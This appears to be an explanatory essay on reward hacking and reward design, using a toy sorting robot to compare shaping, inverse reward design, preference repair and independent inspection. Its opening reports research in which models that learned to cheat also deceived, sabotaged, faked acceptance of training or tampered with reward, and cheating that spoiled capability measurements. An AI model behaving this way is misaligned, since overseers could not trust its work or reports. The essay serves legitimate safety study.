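A model that learns to cheat can also start to misbehave in ways that never earned reward. Researchers at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that reward hacking learned in training went together, under some conditions, with deception, sabotage and pretending to accept the training. Other researchers trained models on low-stakes reward hacks and found that they went on to new kinds of hacking and sometimes to unrelated harmful behaviour. A habit in the narrow sense can't explain sabotage if sabotage was never rewarded. Pursuit of reward doesn't obviously explain it either, unless the sabotage would have brought the model more reward. It looks more as though training changed the model's general idea of how to behave, so that learning to cheat made other misconduct more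 likely. But the Anthropic result held only under some conditions, so learning to cheat does not always have this effect.

In an earlier experiment, Anthropic tested the pursuit of reward more directly by gradually leading a version of Claude towards changing its own reward function. The model did so in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials. Turner takes this as support for his view, and it does show that a system can have the chance to tamper with its reward and almost never take it. The result is weaker evidence about models that would seek reward in less obvious ways, such as by choosing whichever answer the grader prefers.

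By 2026, models cheated often enough to spoil measurements of their abilities. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, it estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored attempts that involved cheating. METR considered none of these estimates robust. These estimates show how much cheating can affect a score, but not why the model cheated.

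### Telling the explanations apart

All three explanations predict the same behaviour for as long as conditions stay as they were in training. An experimenter has to change something, and to do so before any further training can adjust the system to the change. Suppose that a language model controls the sorting robot, so that it can understand an announcement. The explanations then predict different things:

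| Change | Pursues reward | Has a habit | Wants the tokens sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A notice says that wrong placements now earn points, though the owner still wants the tokens sorted | Starts misplacing tokens | Goes on sorting | Goes on sorting |
| A box blocks the usual route to the top line | Finds another way to earn points | Gets stuck or repeats the old movement | Finds another route |
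| A switch adds points without any sorting | Uses the switch | Ignores it | Ignores it |

The notice and the switch help distinguish the pursuit of reward from the other two possibilities. The blocked route distinguishes a habit from a goal, but imperfectly, because a broad enough habit includes ways around boxes.

The results would be harder to interpret for a trained language model. A model that misplaces tokens after reading the notice may just be obeying it as an instruction. The experimenter would have to vary the wording and include cases where the owner's wishes are beyond doubt. It might also matter whether the model believes its reward is still being counted, since a system that seeks reward has no reason to use a switch it thinks is disconnected.

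Turner has made a public prediction on roughly these terms. It fails if someone publishes a credible result in which a system that must choose between getting more reward and doing the task chooses the reward in over 70% of cases, across many kinds of task. The system must also try to influence the reward signal itself, and it must have developed this behaviour through ordinary training, without being instructed to maximise reward or trained on examples of doing so. A second version of the prediction allows that a model may behave this way only because it was trained on text describing AI systems that do. One way to check would be to repeat the result with a model whose training text never mentioned AI.

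## Whether a reward can be tied more closely to the goal

Even if a trained system never seeks reward for its own sake, the reward still shapes what it learns, so a designer has good reason to improve it. A system can score well without meeting the goal because something important goes unmeasured, as when no sensor registers cracked tokens. The designer may also give the wrong weight to something that is measured, as with the bonus that made holding a token above the line forever the best policy. Finally, the number may refer to the wrong thing, so that a red light shone into the camera counts as a red token. Most remedies fix only one of these faults.

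### Extra points that cancel out

In 1999, the computer scientists Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a safe way to add points for intermediate steps, called potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, which is higher for more promising states. When the system moves from *s* to *s*′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

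where γ is the discount factor. When γ = 1, later points count as much as earlier ones, and *F* is simply the change in potential. If a robot goes from state A to B to C and back to A, the extra points add up to

[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0

Each potential is added once and subtracted once around the loop, so the robot earns nothing extra however many times it goes round.

The robot that held its token forever shows the difference this makes. Give the holding state a potential of 2 and the other states 0:

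| Step | Ordinary reward | Extra points |
|---|---|---|
| Picks up a token and holds it above the right line | −1 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| Keeps holding it | −1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| Delivers it | 20 | 0 − 2 = −2 |
| Goes back to waiting | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

Picking up a token now brings an immediate gain, which helps a system that has never made a delivery. Holding the token for longer earns nothing more, and a full cycle earns 19 points with or without the shaping. Marklund and colleagues showed that a reward function can fail badly when it mixes in the value of a state at every step. Potential-based shaping can use the same value safely because it adds only the change in that value between steps.

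Over a whole run, the extra points add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. If all runs start in the same state and the designer sets the final potential to zero, every run gets the same total addition, so the ranking of runs stays the same. This holds even if the potentials are bad guesses, though these may slow learning.

The guarantee also preserves a wrong ranking of runs. Whatever potentials the designer chooses, the fast run that cracked nine tokens still beats the careful one by 19 points to 16. Shaping only prevents a weighting mistake in the added encouragement. But a designer can use the same arithmetic in the main reward, by rewarding changes in the number of tokens on the right lines. Lifting a sorted token then loses 1 point and putting it back earns 1, so the re-sorting loop that scored 44 would score 1.

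### The written reward as evidence

To rank the fast run below the careful one, a system needs information about the goal that isn't in the score. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) look for this information in the circumstances under which the designer wrote the score. In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to drive to a target and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her test maps contain no lava, so her reward function doesn't mention it. A robot that takes the function literally will drive straight through lava the first time it encounters any.

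A reward function with a penalty for lava would have produced exactly the same driving on Alice's maps. Her silence about lava is therefore no evidence that she doesn't mind it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour, by their own real standards, in the setting they have in mind:

probability of writing this reward, given the goal ∝ *e*<sup>β × true value of the behaviour it produces in that setting</sup>

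The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β expresses how good a designer the robot assumes the person is. The robot then uses the written reward to infer which goals would have made the person likely to write it.

Suppose that the designer of the sorting robot could have written a reward with the 4-point penalty or one without it, and tested the robot at low speed. The robot considers two possible goals. Either a wrong placement really is as bad as losing 4 points, or it doesn't matter at all:

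| Written reward | Behaviour in the tests | True value if errors matter | True value if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the penalty | 14 right, 0 wrong | 14 | 14 |
| Without it | 16 right, 4 wrong | 16 − 16 = 0 | 16 |

With β = 1, a designer who cares about errors would almost certainly write the penalty, while one who doesn't would write it with probability *e*<sup>14</sup>/(*e*<sup>14</sup> + *e*<sup>16</sup>), or about 12%. If the robot initially considers both kinds of designer equally likely, seeing the penalty raises its confidence that errors matter from 50% to 89%.

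The robot learns nothing about cracks, because the gripper never closed fast enough in the tests to crack anything. Every reward the designer might have written was therefore worth the same whether or not cracks mattered. If the robot also started with even odds that cracks matter, it still has even odds when it reaches the plant. If the two possibilities are that a cracked token loses 0 points or 5 points, the fast run is worth either 19 points or 19 − 45 = −26. The careful run is worth 16 either way, so a robot that plans for the worst case will work carefully.

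The paper compares this to ordinary conversation. People who hear "some of the apples are red" usually conclude that not all of them are, since a speaker who meant all would have said so. Similarly, the robot interprets a reward by considering what else the designer could have written.

The method can also help when a number refers to the wrong thing, if the robot has more than one sensor. In one of the paper's test maps, two sensors that always agreed in training disagree about some squares, with one detecting grass and the other detecting the target. The literal robot relies on the sensor named in its reward and heads for those squares. The cautious robot goes to a target that both sensors recognise. A sorting robot with a camera and a scale could treat a red light in the same way, because the camera would detect a token but the scale would not.

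All of this depends on the designer's tests having gone well. If the robot had cracked tokens during the tests and nobody had noticed, it would take the written reward as evidence that cracks were acceptable. The robot also needs a feature that distinguishes a fast grip from a slow one. A robot that always plans for the worst case may refuse useful work only because the work is new.

The robot usually can't compute the probabilities exactly, because it would have to work out the behaviour that every alternative reward would have produced. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use approximations, which they report did much better than taking the reward literally. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea by letting a designer write a separate reward for each environment and treating all of them as evidence of one underlying goal. An engineer could tune the robot's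 reward for each factory hall separately, without looking for one formula that suits them all.

### Correcting a reward from comparisons

More recent methods use further evidence from people. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* criticises inverse reward design for assuming that the written reward already leads to nearly ideal behaviour. Its method keeps the designer's function and learns a correction to add to it. A person compares a run by a system trained on the current reward with one by a reference policy. Based on this comparison, the method adjusts the correction, retrains the system and repeats the process.

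The method uses a standard formula for such choices:

chance of preferring run A to run B = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−(score of A − score of B)</sup>)

This gives a probability of about 5% that a supervisor would choose the careful run (16) over the fast one (19), so that choice is strong evidence that the scores are wrong. The correction could raise the careful run's score or lower the fast one's. The method favours lowering the score of the rejected run, because most known cases of reward hacking involve rewards that are too generous. Where the supervisor agrees with the written reward, the method is designed to leave it unchanged.

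On a set of simulated tasks known to cause reward hacking, the method matched or beat competing methods and needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. But the researchers generated the preferences from the true reward, so their simulated judges accounted for everything that mattered. A real supervisor who watched two videos and missed the cracks would prefer the fast run, and that preference would seem to confirm the designer's reward.

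*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes how a reward learned from preferences can mislead:

learned reward = α × true acceptability + (1 − α) × spurious feature

Suppose people rated photographs of bins and preferred neat rows, and α is 0.4. A neat bin of cracked tokens then scores 0.6, while a bin of usable tokens in a heap scores only 0.4. If careful workers had packed the training bins, the neat bins would also have held the good tokens, and the reward would have looked accurate. The paper gives its own example, in which training on a similar reward lowers the true rate of acceptable results.

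*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) aims to weaken learning wherever the reward is likely to be far from the true one. That should help if the system can recognise such situations. But the fast run may not look doubtful, because the robot did put 23 tokens on the right line.

### Rewards written in words

Designers could avoid some weighting mistakes by stating the goal in words and letting software work out the numbers. Zhao and Campos (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Agent Training with Goals for Real World Tasks*, describe an addition to Microsoft's Inkling language that lets an engineer state goals with five commands: reach, drive, avoid, minimize and maximize. The engineer gives each command a measured quantity and a range. For "maximize", the reward is the amount by which the quantity exceeds its lower bound, and for "minimize" it is the amount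 by which the quantity stays below its upper bound. A later version was planned to let engineers join two goals with "and", and the reward would then be the smaller of the two margins.

Suppose that an engineer asks for more than 10 tokens sorted and fewer than 2 on the wrong line, and each run earns the smaller of its two margins. The careful run sorts 16 with no errors, so its margins are 6 and 2 and it earns 2. The fast run sorts 24 with one error, so its margins are 14 and 1 and it earns 1. If the engineer raises the error bound from 2 to 10, the careful run earns 6 and the fast run earns 9, which reverses the order. The engineer is still setting weights, but does so through the bounds, which may be easier to discuss in a factory. Neither version counts cracks, because every command needs a measured quantity.

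Language models can help turn ordinary sentences into rewards. *Language to rewards for robotic skill synthesis* (Yu and Xia, 2023) describes a system in which a language model first expands a user's instruction into a detailed description of the movement, then turns that description into reward code. A planner of the same general kind as the blogger's uses the code to choose the movements. Users can read and correct the description without understanding the code. But the model could not reliably write a reward from scratch, so engineers supplied terms for it to combine. A user who added "and don't crack anything" would get no protection against cracks unless one of those terms covered them.

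In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) let the system learn what its basic terms refer to. They train a classifier on recorded situations labelled with simple facts, such as whether a box is in a drawer or whether the robot has lifted it. A person can then combine these facts into the stages of a reward machine, and the system trains itself using rewards it calculates from its own classifier. This resembles Harnad's zebra example, because a system that has learned "red" and "triangle" separately can pursue a red triangle without having learned the combination.

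In one test, a simulated robot arm worked with two drawers and three boxes. No recorded example involved touching more than one box, but the robot learned to pick up all three in a given order. When told to hold the red box up for as long as possible, it scored 1,538 on average, about twice the score of the best recorded example. The robot learned nothing useful without potential-based shaping.

This connects the words in a reward to the world, within the limits of the labels. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the formal language removes ambiguity about how the basic facts combine, but not about the facts themselves. If the people who label tokens "usable" look only at the tops, the robot will learn that "usable" means having an undamaged top.

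Some designers skip the special vocabulary and let a model that handles both images and text judge whether a robot has succeeded. Li and colleagues note that such models are known to struggle or hallucinate on long, complex tasks. An average error rate would also understate the problem, because training strengthens whatever behavior is rewarded. If the judge wrongly approves 1% of failed attempts, a robot that fails 10,000 times in training receives 100 rewards for failure. If the judge wrongly approves one odd movement every time, the robot may end up making that movement on every attempt, as the robot that fooled its classifier did.

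The blogger has moved further from rewards than any of these researchers. By December 2025, the blog was arguing that a robot doesn't need to solve an optimisation problem at all, because it can listen to a human operator. The model is the adventure game *Maniac Mansion*, in which the player directs the characters with 15 commands shown on the screen. The hard problems go to the person outside the machine. (Another of the blogger's prototypes reverses the roles. Software issues a command such as "walkto topright" and scores the result by distance, while a person steers the robot.)

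An operator can notice a crack, change priorities in the middle of a shift and ignore a red light, so this approach can fix all three faults. But it relies on the human judgement that the score was supposed to replace. In the blogger's sample run, the robot picked up a token every 5.75 seconds, so directing each pick would save the operator little effort over sorting the tokens by hand. The approach makes more sense for commands that cover an hour's work, but then the robot has to decide what the operator would want in the meantime.

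### Several readings at once

Stuart Armstrong considers a symbol grounded if it stays reliable evidence of what it refers to. He has also suggested how a machine might act when it can't tell what its reward refers to. Suppose that people train an AI on videos of happy humans. The training fits two goals they might have in mind, making people happy or making more such videos. Armstrong proposes that the AI keep both goals and give each diminishing returns, so that the first success at a goal is worth more than the thousandth. The AI may still make far too many videos, but it will also do something for people.

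The sorting robot could be similarly unsure whether its reward is for tokens on the right line or for camera images of them. Suppose the two interpretations are equally likely and need separate work, and the value of pursuing each is the square root of the time spent on it. The robot then does best by dividing its time equally, so the plant gets half a shift of sorting. Without diminishing returns, the robot would spend the whole shift on whichever interpretation was easier to satisfy.

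John Wentworth objected that this works only if the machine considers very few readings. A detailed model of the world contains an enormous number of them. With a thousand equally likely readings that each need separate work, the machine would spend a thousandth of the shift sorting.

Another participant in the discussion replied that there would also be a great many versions of the right reading, and the same square roots show that this reply has some force. If good sorting satisfies *k* of the thousand readings and each of the others needs its own work, then

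share of time spent sorting = *k*²/(*k*² + 1,000 − *k*)

With *k* = 30, the share is 48%, so the number of readings matters less than how many of them the same work would satisfy. Wentworth's side can answer that the 30 versions may differ in important ways. Only one of them may exclude cracked tokens, and a robot that sorts fast would satisfy the other 29. Armstrong's proposal therefore protects much better against a reward that refers to something entirely wrong than against one that refers to nearly the right thing.

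### Values in place of proxies

Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports a talk that the philosopher Ruth Chang gave at Oxford in February 2025. Chang argued that designers aim at something evaluative, such as the best candidate for a job, but give the machine a non-evaluative proxy, such as similarity to the CVs of current employees. She thinks no such proxy can stand in for a value across a wide range of circumstances. She recommends machines that process evaluative facts themselves, with a separate small system for each distinct kind of evaluative problem.

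On a sorting line, "weighs 20 grams" would be a non-evaluative fact and "usable" an evaluative one. It is hard to see how a program could process the two differently. An inspector could enter "usable", or a classifier could learn the word from inspectors' decisions, but the machine would receive a symbol either way. The proposal would still matter, because the symbol would record a person's judgement of the whole token, and an inspector can reject a token for a fault that nobody had listed. Chang's objection to proxies is also weakest here, because it concerns wide ranges of circumstances and a sorting line involves a narrow range.

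Her second criticism is about weighting. In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in an Oxford student newspaper, she rejects the assumption that one of two values must be better than, worse than or equal to the other. Lengths and weights compare in only those three ways, but she thinks values can also be "on a par". Two options are on a par when each is better in some respects and they are roughly as good overall, but not equal.

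A single score for each run cannot show that the careful and fast runs are on a par. If their scores were equal, one more usable token would make the careful run better, whereas if they are on a par, one more token may still not make it better than the fast one. A program could instead give each run a range, such as 14 to 18 for the careful run and 15 to 20 for the fast one, and ask a person to choose whenever the ranges overlap. One extra token would move the careful run to 15 to 19, and the ranges would still overlap.

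Ranges like these usually express uncertainty, but Chang argues in *Human in the Loop!* that hard choices are different. When options are merely uncertain, she thinks nothing about the options themselves rules out flipping a coin, whereas in a hard choice the options themselves never make a coin flip permissible. People can commit to one of the options, which in her view makes it more valuable, or, as Cheng reports, they can drift into one without committing. The program would therefore have to distinguish ranges that overlap because of a poor camera from ranges that overlap because values really conflict, and the ranges themselves don't contain that information.

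*The Parity Model*, a page from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a project led by Chang to build such systems. In its hiring example, the software flags a hard choice, a committee decides what matters most, and the decision changes how the software treats later candidates. The page says the project will last one year and use simplified "toy" models, so it is too early to say how well the idea can be computed. A factory could use part of it without new mathematics. Managers could decide once for each product how to trade speed against care, which would be far more practical than stopping the line for every token.

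### A camera for cracks

A plant that discovers cracked tokens will probably want to install a camera to detect them, but that might not be enough. In *Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish digitalisation, which turns the physical world into data, from goal encoding, which turns what people want into an objective. They argue that if both are faulty, fixing only one will not make the system reliable.

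Adding a camera to the sorting robot shows this clearly. Let the penalty be 1 point for each crack that the camera detects:

| Damage camera | Penalty for cracks | Careful run | Fast run | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 16 | 19 | Fast |
| Yes | No | 16 | 19 | Fast |
| No | Yes | 16 | 19 | Fast |
| Yes | Yes | 16 | 19 − 9 = 10 | Careful |

A camera without a penalty collects pictures that have no effect on the planner, and a penalty without a camera never applies.

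Stated this generally, the claim is nearly a truism, since fixing one of two broken parts leaves the other broken. It is useful mainly because different people are often responsible for the two parts. An engineer who sees the third row might keep raising the penalty and wonder why nothing changes. Xiao and colleagues add that no amount of optimisation can fully make up for what the measurements leave out.

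The paper's most convincing case is drilling for oil, gas or minerals. Measurements from the surface fit many different arrangements of rock underground. Designers then train models for accuracy, which treats all errors alike, although a dry hole can cost millions of dollars and many other errors cost little. Better measurements would not make the training objective account for these costs, and a better objective could not reveal rock that the instruments missed. The paper's other cases come from surgery and power grids, and none come from a sorting plant. It interprets these failures after the event, and it acknowledges that its framework is conceptual and provides no method for detecting mismatches.

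The last row of the table also assumes that the camera detects every crack. If it is mounted overhead, it misses cracks on the undersides. Suppose that a planner with a good model of the camera turns each cracked token over, and that the extra time reduces the fast run from 24 tokens to 22. With one token on the wrong line and nine hidden cracks, the score is 21 − 4 = 17, which is again higher than the careful run's score. The plant gets 12 usable tokens, two fewer than before the camera was installed.

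A second camera underneath would stop this, but it wouldn't show whether a token was weak inside, whether the gripper was wearing out, or whether the tokens would fit the customer's machine next month. Each new measurement leaves fewer things the robot can sacrifice without losing points, but the designer still doesn't know how many remain, so somebody has to keep checking the tokens.

### A check that nobody optimised

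The simplest safeguard is to judge the results by a measure that was not used in training. Li and colleagues did this in their robot experiment. One of the rival systems they tested learned its reward for each task directly from examples. It did very well by that reward but scored close to zero by the true definition of the tasks, which the researchers had kept out of training. Anyone looking only at the learned reward would have missed the failure.

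In a plant, the equivalent is to take some tokens out of the bins and examine them. After the original fast run, 9 of the 23 tokens on the right line have cracks. The chance that five tokens picked at random are all sound is

(14 × 13 × 12 × 11 × 10)/(23 × 22 × 21 × 20 × 19) ≈ 6%

so even this small check exposes the problem 94% of the time, without a new sensor or a better formula.

Rare faults are much harder to catch. If 1% of tokens are damaged, an inspector must examine 299 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. That is practical for coloured tokens, but not if the test destroys the product or a single failure can kill someone. Choosing which runs to check also helps. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) finds that when training makes language models worse by their true standard, the main cause is errors in the reward for the highest-scoring answers. By analogy, a plant should take a good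 part of its sample from the shifts with the best scores, which managers are least likely to question.

An inspector can also overlook whatever the designer overlooked. Someone who checks only for cracks will pass a token that is slightly too wide for the customer's machine. It is therefore better for someone who has to use the tokens to check them, though by then faulty ones will already have caused some harm.

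The check also loses its independence once people use it to choose between systems. Suppose a designer tries 20 versions of the reward function, all as bad as the original, and keeps the first that passes the five-token check. Each has a 6% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.94<sup>20</sup>, or about 71%. The designer has then optimised for the check, even though it was never part of the reward function. Examining five new tokens from the chosen version would usually reveal the mistake, as long as the designer doesn't respond to a failure by trying the next version.
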